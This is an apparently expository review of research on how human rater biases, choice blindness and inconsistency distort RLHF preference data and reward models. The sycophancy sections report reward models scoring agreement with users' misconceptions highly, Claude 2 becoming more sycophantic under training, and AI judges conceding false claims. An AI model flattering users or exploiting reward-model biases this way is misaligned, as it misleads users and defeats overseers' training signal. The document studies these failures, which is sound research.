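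Without labels, raters could barely tell which text a human had written. They guessed wrong about half the time for introductions and arguments, and 43% of the time for summaries. Hiding the source should therefore work well against the bias. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on biased preferences could also teach models to write prose that raters think is human. That could happen only if some AI answers seem more human than others.

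### What raters think the system can do

Raters' choices may also depend on how capable they believe the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but dangerous if it doesn't. Two raters with the same values could therefore choose different roads if they disagree about how well the car will drive.

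The team modeled this by replacing each score in the Bradley-Terry formula with k × v. Here v is the value of the actions shown if the system goes on to perform as well as the rater expects, and k is how consistently the rater picks the higher-value option.

To test whether beliefs affect preferences, the researchers recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive well, another saw it swerve across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in all of them, but in one clip of each pair it drove faster and left less room for error, for example by overtaking a slow car.

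People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the good driving. The difference was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Neither group differed reliably from people who had seen no introductory video.

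The result is also fragile. Attention checks reduced the sample from 259 people to 146, and the team randomly dropped eight more to leave 46 in each group. The analysis used only answers that people said they were extremely confident in. Seeing a crash could have changed how confident people felt. If it did, this filter would have kept different kinds of answers in each group, and random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

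Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to show how raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities could affect training. They trained agents to cross a grid with dangerous squares, using preferences from simulated raters. Some agents had full control of their moves, while others moved at random some of the time. Agents with full control earned an average of 7.92 points when the rater knew this, and 3.47 when the rater thought half their moves were random. When half the moves were random, agents averaged −7.36 with an accurate rater and −8.45 with a rater who assumed full control, because that rater's preferences taught them to walk too close to the danger. But when 10% of moves were random, agents did better with a rater who assumed none were than with one who knew the true figure.

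The team also proved a limit on the damage in a simplified case. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, then

loss in the trained system's performance ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts relative to the step before. When γ is 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the misjudgement. The proof assumes that raters make no random errors and that training follows every preference exactly.

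None of this was tested on language models. When a chatbot answers a factual question, the rater sees the whole answer, so beliefs about what the system will do next should matter little. They could matter more when raters judge part of a longer task. A rater who thinks a coding agent is unreliable might prefer a small fix over a thorough rewrite of the program, even if the agent could have completed the rewrite successfully.

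### Choices that people fail to recognise

All of these studies treat a rater's choice as a real preference, even if a biased one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) questioned this assumption using a method called choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then showed them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time.

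Wu asked 50 crowd workers to choose between pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. After some choices, a new page showed the response the worker had supposedly picked and asked for a written reason. In four of each worker's 20 comparisons, the page instead showed the response the worker had rejected. Workers did not report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

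One participant chose a careful answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, which explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the answer they had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and they praised it as "specific and accurate".

However, most people did not adopt the swapped answer so completely. Only 21% of the written reasons clearly described the response on the screen, while 34.5% described the one the person had originally chosen. Another 35.5% were too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). People who described their original choice seem to have remembered what they liked and either not noticed or not mentioned that the page showed something else. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the swaps although they had reported none at the time.

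The experiment shows that a developer can't rely on raters to catch a recording error and can't treat a fluent written reason as proof of a firm preference. The 91% figure is not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong, because in ordinary rating the platform records the original choice and nobody swaps it. Many platforms also keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice.

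Asking the same rater the same question again tests more directly whether a preference is stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend such checks in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* because people often answer survey questions on which they have no settled opinion. They expect the problem to be worst for questions about values, and accept that raters probably have real preferences when one response is clearly better. They found that inconsistency was not random in two datasets of human ratings. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority judgement about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The same wording or layout can sway all the raters who have no firm view, so their errors may not cancel out.

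Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. After each model had chosen a response and given its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim 4% to 33% of the time. Four of the 15 models accepted it more often when they had given only their choice and so had no reasons to reread. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. One model accepted it less often, and six almost always objected either way. When a user instead said that the other response was much better, the median model gave up its choice 91% of the time, among the 13 models with valid results.

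To test how wrong labels affect reward models, Wu randomly reversed some of the preferences in the HH-RLHF dataset and trained two small reward models on the result. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for the better and worse responses shrank faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did far more harm than reversing the clearest 30%, which is a concern because raters probably get close comparisons wrong most often.

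Wu then used these reward models for best-of-N selection, which means generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model trained on the original labels judged the selected answers. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less selection improved the answers. With half of them reversed, selection worked no better than choosing at random, as expected, because such labels contain no information. But the faulty reward models' own scores kept rising as N grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

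Wu's reversals were random, whereas the biases in this section favour particular kinds of answer. Random errors make a reward model learn less about quality. A model trained on the ratings in Hosking's experiment could also learn to reward an authoritative tone.

### Crowd workers and experts

Crowd workers are a reasonable stand-in for the people behind some older preference data. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic chose workers for its HH-RLHF dataset mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It banned a few people who did very poor work, but otherwise did not filter workers by how well they agreed with others, hoping that a large and varied dataset would make up for this. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices about 63% of the time, and Wu's participants did so 56% of the time, while random choice would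 give 50%.

Developers now also hire specialists. Recruiters have advertised jobs paying lawyers $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which supplies specialists to AI developers, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

None of the experiments in this section tested these specialists. They should catch more of the errors that require knowledge of a field, which is where Beck's participants did worst. Hosking's results are weaker evidence that expertise helps, because the researchers who found so many more errors were checking recipes and product descriptions, and may just have been more careful. Experts may also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, as the national security professionals in Logg's study did. *Just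 Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers shifted their labels towards a language model's suggestions, but it does not show whether experts would do the same.

The work has also changed. On one Mercor project that 凤凰网 describes, hundreds of people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what a good answer must contain. Each task took several hours. People who write the ideal answer first have no AI suggestion to accept, and they can compare the model's answer with their own. A list of requirements should also reduce the influence of tone on the verdict, but it won't remove the effect entirely, because Hosking's raters were asked specifically about factual errors and still missed most of those in the authoritative answers.

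Professionals don't always work within their profession. One former journalist on that project, whom the report calls Katya, lost the work within days when Mercor cancelled it. Her next assignment was to rate chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Her training began early on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she kept rating until she had to sleep. The experiments with crowd workers are probably a fair guide to work like this.

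The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to specialists working in their own field, but the difference between easy and hard errors probably will. Expertise makes more errors easy to catch, while better models produce longer work with fewer obvious mistakes. A software engineer would probably judge the two explanations of the faulty program better than a crowd worker, but might still choose the confident one if they had only a few minutes and couldn't run the program.

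## What existing preference datasets and reward models show

Some of the preference datasets that developers have used are public, so researchers can check them for the errors expected from the experiments. If many raters mark down hedged answers, for example, hedges should be more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones. Researchers have found several such patterns, both in the data and in the reward models trained on it. It is harder to tell whether a pattern comes from raters' misjudgements or from real differences in quality.

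### How researchers look for bias in recorded choices

Researchers first label each pair of answers for features that might matter, such as which answer is more polite or more confident. A person, a word search or a language model can do the labelling. They then fit a statistical model that predicts the rater's choice from the labels, usually a logistic regression. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but builds the difference in scores out of features:

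P(A preferred to B) = σ(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ)

Each x is 1 if answer A shows the feature more than B, −1 if B shows it more, and 0 if they show it equally. Each a is the weight of that feature, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the total into a probability. A weight of 0 means the feature does not help to predict the choice.

A feature's weight can reflect something else that tends to come with the feature, because features aren't assigned at random. For example, in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that answers stressing environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win in the Community Alignment dataset, even though three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the team read the answers, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked.

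Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn any feature that predicts raters' choices, whether or not the feature influenced those choices. The cause of a choice may therefore not matter much for training, and a feature's weight is better evidence of what a model might learn than of why people chose as they did.

The datasets also almost never record what raters think of AI. Without that information, researchers can't check whether sceptics, who caught more errors in Beck's experiment, choose differently from enthusiasts. And since an AI usually wrote both answers, researchers can rarely compare human and machine authors. They can use the data to look for the effects of confident wording and overlooked errors, but not to measure algorithm aversion or appreciation directly.

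### Agreeing with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, and a regression on those labels correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in a separate set of 1,000 pairs. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the features predicted choices almost as well as the much larger model did.

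The best predictor was whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. An authoritative tone came second, ahead of empathy and relevance, and truthfulness came fifth. GPT-4's instructions described authoritative answers as confident, commanding or forceful, and possibly lacking in nuance, so this result agrees with Hosking's finding that crowd workers preferred assertive answers.

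Each effect was small. With everything else equal, a single feature raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to at most about 56%. But the effects can add up. An answer with four effects of that size in its favour would win about 72% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues tested how stable the ranking was by repeating the analysis with a sixth of the data left out, and again with one feature left out. Matching the user's views always ranked near the top, but an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher.

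Agreement with the user's views ranked first, but there are reasons to interpret that ranking cautiously. It combined two features, agreement with views the user had stated and with views the user had implied, while the others were single features. The label also covers harmless agreement, such as suggesting vegetarian recipes to someone who prefers them. Truthfulness may matter more than its rank suggests, because GPT-4 can probably judge tone more reliably than truth, and labelling errors make a feature look less important.

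### Persuasive answers to mistaken users

A more direct test offers a choice between a true answer and a false one that agrees with the user. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and prepared three replies to a user who believed each one. The first only corrected the user, with a reply such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." The second corrected the user and explained why. The third agreed with the user. To make this reply convincing, the team generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. In the sun example, it claimed that the sun looks white in NASA's photographs because of special camera filters.

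The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply to a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because a bare correction tells the user almost nothing and the model may have been rewarding detail. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored it higher. But when the misconceptions were sorted into eight groups by their plausibility to Claude 2, the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time in the most plausible group.

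Five crowd workers compared each pair of replies, one sycophantic and the other an explained correction. They mostly chose the correction, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They could not search the internet and were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs. The experiment therefore measured whether people could spot a persuasive falsehood, rather than whether they enjoyed hearing that they were right. Raters who write their own prompts may both miss such falsehoods and favour replies that agree with them.

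Sharma and colleagues also used the preference model to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a language model instructed to agree with users. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge that always favoured the truth made the selection. So the preference model often selected a sycophantic reply when a true one was available.

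The same preference model increased or reduced sycophancy depending on how it was used. As Anthropic used it to train Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise writing that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the team used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an ordinary language model, the chosen replies were less likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems or endorse their wrong answers to factual questions. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

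### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets for the hedges and emphatic phrases that they had catalogued in chatbots' answers. Both were slightly more common in the texts that lost:

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain an emphatic phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Because every comparison has one winner and one loser, these figures imply that hedged texts won about 47% of the time and emphatic texts about 48%. In direct comparisons between kinds of text, plain texts won 9% more often than emphatic ones, while hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Raters therefore favoured plain statements and showed no preference for emphatic wording. Players of the trivia game had trusted plain statements almost as much as emphatic ones.

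OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained a reward model on the four datasets. Zhou and colleagues gave this model short replies to questions about capital cities, built from 30 common phrases. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic replies 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a hedged reply with the average score would have more than a 99% chance of losing to an average plain reply and about a 94% chance of losing to an average emphatic one.

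The reward model thus seems to penalize hedges far more than the raters did. Part of the difference comes from the test, whose replies differed in little except wording. The answers in the datasets also differed in content, length and much else, which would have hidden some of the raters' reaction to hedges.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, but the hedged answers may just have been worse. The team did not report whether the answers in the datasets were correct. In another part of the study, they asked nine language models to express their certainty while answering exam questions. Answers with emphatic phrases were right 53% of the time, and answers with hedges 32%. If a rater compared one answer of each kind, always chose a right answer over a wrong one, and otherwise tossed a coin, they would choose the emphatic answer about 60% of the time. Hedging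 may have tracked accuracy more or less closely in the models behind the datasets than in these nine, but differences in accuracy alone could explain a gap of 8%.

The four datasets also differ in how well they can show what people prefer. Three contain human judgements. These are HH-RLHF and two datasets from OpenAI, one of answers to questions and one of summaries. The fourth is titled "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that its preferences did not come from human raters. The published percentages combine all four, so they don't show whether the pattern would hold without that dataset. In the summaries, a phrase like "I'm not sure" may also describe the doubts of the person whose text the model was summarising.

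Comparing models at different stages of training gives some independent evidence of a penalty on hedges. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the versions without RLHF used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the version with RLHF used more emphatic phrases. Llama 2 models changed in the same direction between the base version and the version with both fine-tuning and RLHF. A penalty on hedges would produce this change, although developers also changed things other than the reward between versions.

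### The same answer with and without a hedge

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording by keeping the answer constant. They tested five reward models, including the one that led a widely used ranking at the time, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Some answers were plain ("The answer is...") and others began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

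The team argues that a good reward model should score the four possible answers in this order:

plain and right ≥ hedged and right ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ plain and wrong

Some penalty for hedging a right answer is therefore acceptable, but a hedged right answer should still beat a wrong one. In practice, hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table gives this fall for each model, along with two results from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects:

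| Reward model | Average fall in accuracy when the right answer was hedged | Preferred hedged right answer to plain wrong answer (MMLU) | Preferred hedged wrong answer to plain wrong answer (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 46% | 38% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 57% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 56% | 6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 46% | 2% |
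| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | 31% | 3% |

The fall in accuracy comes from questions where the reward model favoured the right answer in plain wording but switched to a wrong one when hedging was added. On those questions, the hedge outweighed the model's other information about the answer. A judge that could not tell right from wrong might reasonably treat a hedge as a warning, but that can't fully explain the fall.

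The first model in the table is the one that Zhou and colleagues tested. It penalizes hedges the least, probably in part because its accuracy was low to begin with and had little room to fall. The four newer models are much more accurate overall, but all of them penalize hedges more.

One result suggests that the penalty for hedging is not inevitable. On PlausibleQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, the AllenAI model scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged one 85% of the time when it could identify the right answer, but only 24% of the time when it could not. This is roughly how a reward model should behave, since it favours hedges where it is likely to be wrong. The other four models usually scored the plain version higher in both cases.

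Fein and colleagues have good evidence that reward models penalise hedges, but this does not prove that human raters do. Skywork's developers used both people and AI models to curate their preference data, and AI judges may have their own biases. A reward model could also learn the penalty from data in which hedged answers were worse, and then apply it to hedged answers that are correct.

### Length, lists and jargon

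Reward models also respond to other features that raters can see more easily than correctness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of these features. In their jargon example, a plain remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated answer to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the general effects of rewriting for the effect of the feature.

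Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges:

disagreement rate = pairs where the model and the human majority differ ÷ all pairs

The models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average. For reward models, the rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. Overall, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features, while a strong reward model clearly favoured them. The presence of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's.

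Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 examples from the training data for the four reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, technical language often comes with a more expert explanation, so raters may have chosen answers for their expertise, and the reward model may have learned to score jargon highly. If so, a reward model can acquire a bias that its raters do not have. Some of this data also came from language models rather than people, which makes it harder to judge how much the raters contributed to the bias.

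The models acting as judges chose the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges may therefore make sycophancy worse.

A known bias, such as reward models' preference for long answers, can reverse. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a right and a wrong solution to school mathematics problems, each about 180 words long, and then lengthened the right one to an average of 477 words. At the original length, the older OpenAssistant model performed at about chance, choosing the right answer 49.5% of the time, but it chose the longer right answer 83.7% of the time. The four newer models became less accurate when the right answer was longer. The AllenAI model, for instance, fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long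 answers, and appear to have overcorrected.

Sycophancy has proved more persistent. The same team selected questions that each reward model could judge correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The OpenAssistant model did worst, at 63%, but the AllenAI model was close, at 58%.

The team also found that reward models' scores correlate weakly with how typical an answer is of a particular language model's writing. Across the ten language models they tested, the correlations were usually around 0.1, but between 0.2 and 0.4 for some models. Human raters who compare answers from several companies' models could show a similar bias if they come to recognise and trust a familiar style, but these results come only from reward models.

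### Raters who want different things

All of these audits start from a list of suspected biases, so they can miss ones that nobody thought of. Movva and colleagues instead searched seven datasets for features without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent the difference between two answers using about four of 32 possible features. They then had GPT-5 describe each feature from examples, and used a regression to estimate how the feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

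Several of the features concern how firmly an answer commits itself:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than neutrality | −8 points |
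| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Says that the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 point |

The feature measured in HH-RLHF combines honest doubt with dodging the question, which deserves a lower rating, so the result is weaker evidence of a bias against hedges than it appears. The PRISM raters, who were instructed to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, marked down answers that took a firm side as well as answers that refused to engage. The penalty for uncertainty therefore depends on the topic, and a developer who mixes several datasets may be training on contradictory preferences.

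The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so none of these figures measures whether raters rewarded false statements. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, answers in which a chatbot claimed it could generate images lost slightly more often than answers in which it admitted it could not, which is a small but encouraging result.

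A dataset can also reveal preferences only about features that differ between its answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with different values, so its answers differ more in content. If both answers in every pair sound equally sure, the data can't show how raters respond to confidence, even if their bias is strong. Only about 5% of the texts that Zhou and colleagues searched contained a hedge, so the raters rarely compared a hedged answer with a plain one.

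### Raters who contradict themselves

A regression assumes that each choice reflects what the rater wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt this assumption, looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. Few preference datasets contain such repeated ratings, so they used PRISM and PluriHarms, which collects ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Both datasets use scales that run to 100.

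In PRISM, a rater's scores for near-duplicate material differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. One rater scored the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these and had formed one on the spot in 14. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. These labels are the researchers' interpretation, since nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking.

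PluriHarms shows that rewording a prompt can greatly change the score a rater gives it. It included three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of raters' scores for such pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technically worded request for the same thing.

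Raters who were less consistent than the median gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistencies did not cancel out. The correlation between inconsistency and harm scores was −0.65. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore raised the average score, as well as reversing the 18.6% of majority verdicts mentioned earlier. A developer who treated all the raters alike would have trained a more permissive model than one who kept only the consistent ones.

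The consistent raters were not necessarily right. Someone who gives 100 to every prompt is perfectly consistent, and anyone who scores most prompts near the top of the scale has little room to vary. This ceiling could produce some of the correlation even if inconsistent raters were no more careless than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

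Developers could not easily have screened these raters out beforehand, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Repeating some questions would identify inconsistent raters during the work, but it would not catch the errors in Hosking's experiment, because a rater who is always fooled by an authoritative tone will give the same wrong verdict both times.

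## The mathematics of how rater errors change a trained model

Audits of preference data can't easily separate raters' misjudgements from real differences in quality. Mathematical models avoid this problem because researchers specify the raters' mistakes, then calculate how those mistakes affect training. Some biases cancel out before they affect the reward model, but a modest bias that doesn't cancel can lead to a common behaviour in the trained model.

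### Which biases cancel

Suppose a rater's impression of an answer is the sum of four things:

V = q + s + cC − kN

V is the perceived value of the answer, and q is the merit the rater sees in its content, apart from any errors. The rater's attitude to the source is s, which is positive for algorithm appreciation and negative for algorithm aversion. C is how confident the answer sounds, and c is how much the rater values confidence. N is 1 if the rater notices an error and 0 otherwise, and k is how much a noticed error lowers V. An error the rater misses does not affect V.

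Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing answer A over answer B is σ(V(A) − V(B)), where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the same AI wrote both answers, s appears in both values and drops out:

V(A) − V(B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + c[C(A) − C(B)] − k[N(A) − N(B)]

A rater who distrusts chatbots and one who admires them will therefore make the same choices, provided they notice the same errors and value everything else equally. A preference for confident answers does not cancel out when two answers are compared, because one can sound more confident than the other.

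An absolute score includes the rater's attitude toward algorithms, because there is no comparison with a second answer to cancel it out. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a common model in which a score is the sum of the true reward, the rater's bias, and random noise. Collecting more scores averages out the noise but not the bias, and a bias that differs between answers can reverse their order.

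The team then assumed a milder bias that stretches the scale but keeps the rewards in order. For example, true rewards of 0.5 and 0.9 might become average scores of 0.25 and 0.81. Comparisons gave better guarantees than scores when the scores were extremely biased. They had no provable advantage when both kinds of feedback were equally biased, so comparisons are safer only if they remove some of the bias.

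If a person wrote one answer and an AI wrote the other, the difference between the rater's attitudes toward the two sources remains. In Zhu and colleagues' labelling experiment, raters' choices between encyclopedia introductions changed when the labels were swapped. The size of that change implies a difference of about 0.7 points on the Bradley-Terry scale in favour of the human label, enough to double a text's odds of being chosen. The same calculation gives about 0.3 points for Haverals and Martin's literary texts.

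A rater who corrects a single answer compares it with a personal standard of what is acceptable. A favourable attitude raises how highly the rater values the answer but not the standard, so the rater leaves more errors uncorrected.

Attitudes can also affect ordinary comparisons indirectly, by changing how often raters notice errors. In Beck's experiment, people favourable to AI caught fewer errors than sceptics did. The s in the formula still cancels, but N is 0 more often, so the answer containing the error benefits.

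### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose raters find the two explanations of the faulty program equally good, except that one is confident and wrong while the other is hedged and right. Confidence adds 1 point to an explanation's score, a noticed error subtracts 2, and raters notice 20% of errors.

A rater who misses the error sees a 1-point advantage for the confident answer and chooses it with probability σ(1) = 0.731. A rater who notices the error sees a 1-point disadvantage and chooses it with probability σ(−1) = 0.269. Overall, the confident wrong answer wins with probability

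0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.64

The records don't show which raters noticed the error, so the reward model has to fit the overall 64% preference for the wrong answer. It does so by scoring that answer 0.57 points higher, since σ(0.57) ≈ 0.64. More comparisons would only make this estimate more precise.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same averaging argument to raters' states of mind. Independent shifts in judgement that centre on a stable preference act like noise, and their effect shrinks as the dataset grows. A shift that persistently favours one kind of answer does not average out, even if raters work independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful working conditions cause such persistent shifts and propose ways to test this, but they have no measurements yet.

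Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution for the last stage of training, which balances reward against the penalty for straying from the starting model:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

A weaker penalty means a larger optimisation strength, β. Suppose the starting model gives the confident wrong answer 20% of the time and the hedged right answer 80% of the time, odds of 1 to 4. When β is 5, training multiplies those odds by exp(5 × 0.57), or about 17, and the wrong answer's share rises to about 81%. When β is 1, it rises to only 31%.

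### What harsher raters would change

Algorithm aversion might make raters penalize noticed errors more heavily. For the right answer to win most comparisons, raters must notice 50% of errors if the penalty is 2, but only 34% if it is 4. Even with the higher penalty, at the original detection rate of 20%, the wrong answer would win 59% of comparisons, and training with β at 5 would raise its share from 20% to about 63%.

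The harsher penalty from aversion discourages obvious errors, but it also makes hiding an error more valuable. When a rater misses an error, the answer now avoids losing 4 points of perceived value instead of 2. Missing the error raises the answer's chance of winning from 27% to 73% when the penalty is 2, and from 5% to 73% when it is 4.

However heavily raters penalized the errors they noticed, they would still need to detect at least 32% of errors, because the most a rater can do in response to an error is choose the other answer. Beck's participants detected slightly less than 32% of the errors that required understanding the rules.

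Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain this loss of information in general terms. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, which would include whether the rater noticed an error. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, and the resulting ranking can differ from one based on the answers' average value to raters.

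Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. A minority badly need the information, but their choices don't show how badly, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They also proved that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone when there is hidden context. If the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the ranking learned from comparisons usually matches the ranking by average value. Unnoticed errors don't meet this condition because they affect only the answers that contain them.

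### When training makes a behaviour more common

Shapira and colleagues wanted to know when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Their first theorem applies to any measurable behaviour g:

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) ÷ Z

Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's answers. The covariance is taken over the same answers, and it is positive if g tends to be higher where exp(β × reward) is larger. Training therefore makes a behaviour more common exactly when it is over-represented among high-reward answers, and the highest rewards get more weight as β grows.

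For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where p is the starting share of answers with the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × reward) for answers with and without it. In the worked example, this gives the rise of 61 percentage points from 20% to 81%. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model rarely behaves this way. If only 1% of its answers had been confident and wrong, the same reward gap would have raised the share by 14 points, to 15%. That is a much smaller rise, but still a fifteenfold increase.

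When β is small, the direction of the change depends only on the *mean reward gap*, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap back to raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, then the *mixed-pair bias statistic* is

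B = average of log(P ÷ (1 − P))

The average covers all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, weighted by how often the starting model writes them. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the mean reward gap.

When the fit is imperfect, the team proved that

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε ÷ [δ(1 − δ)]

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and all actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.1, the allowance for error is 0.22, so a B of 0.57 would still guarantee a positive gap.

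### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that gives agreeing answers a lower average score. Shapira and colleagues proved that this can happen with any majority short of 100%. The reward model sets the difference between two answers' scores to the log-odds that raters prefer one over the other, so an agreeing answer preferred 73% of the time scores about 1 point higher than its alternative, while one preferred 2% of the time scores about 4 points lower.

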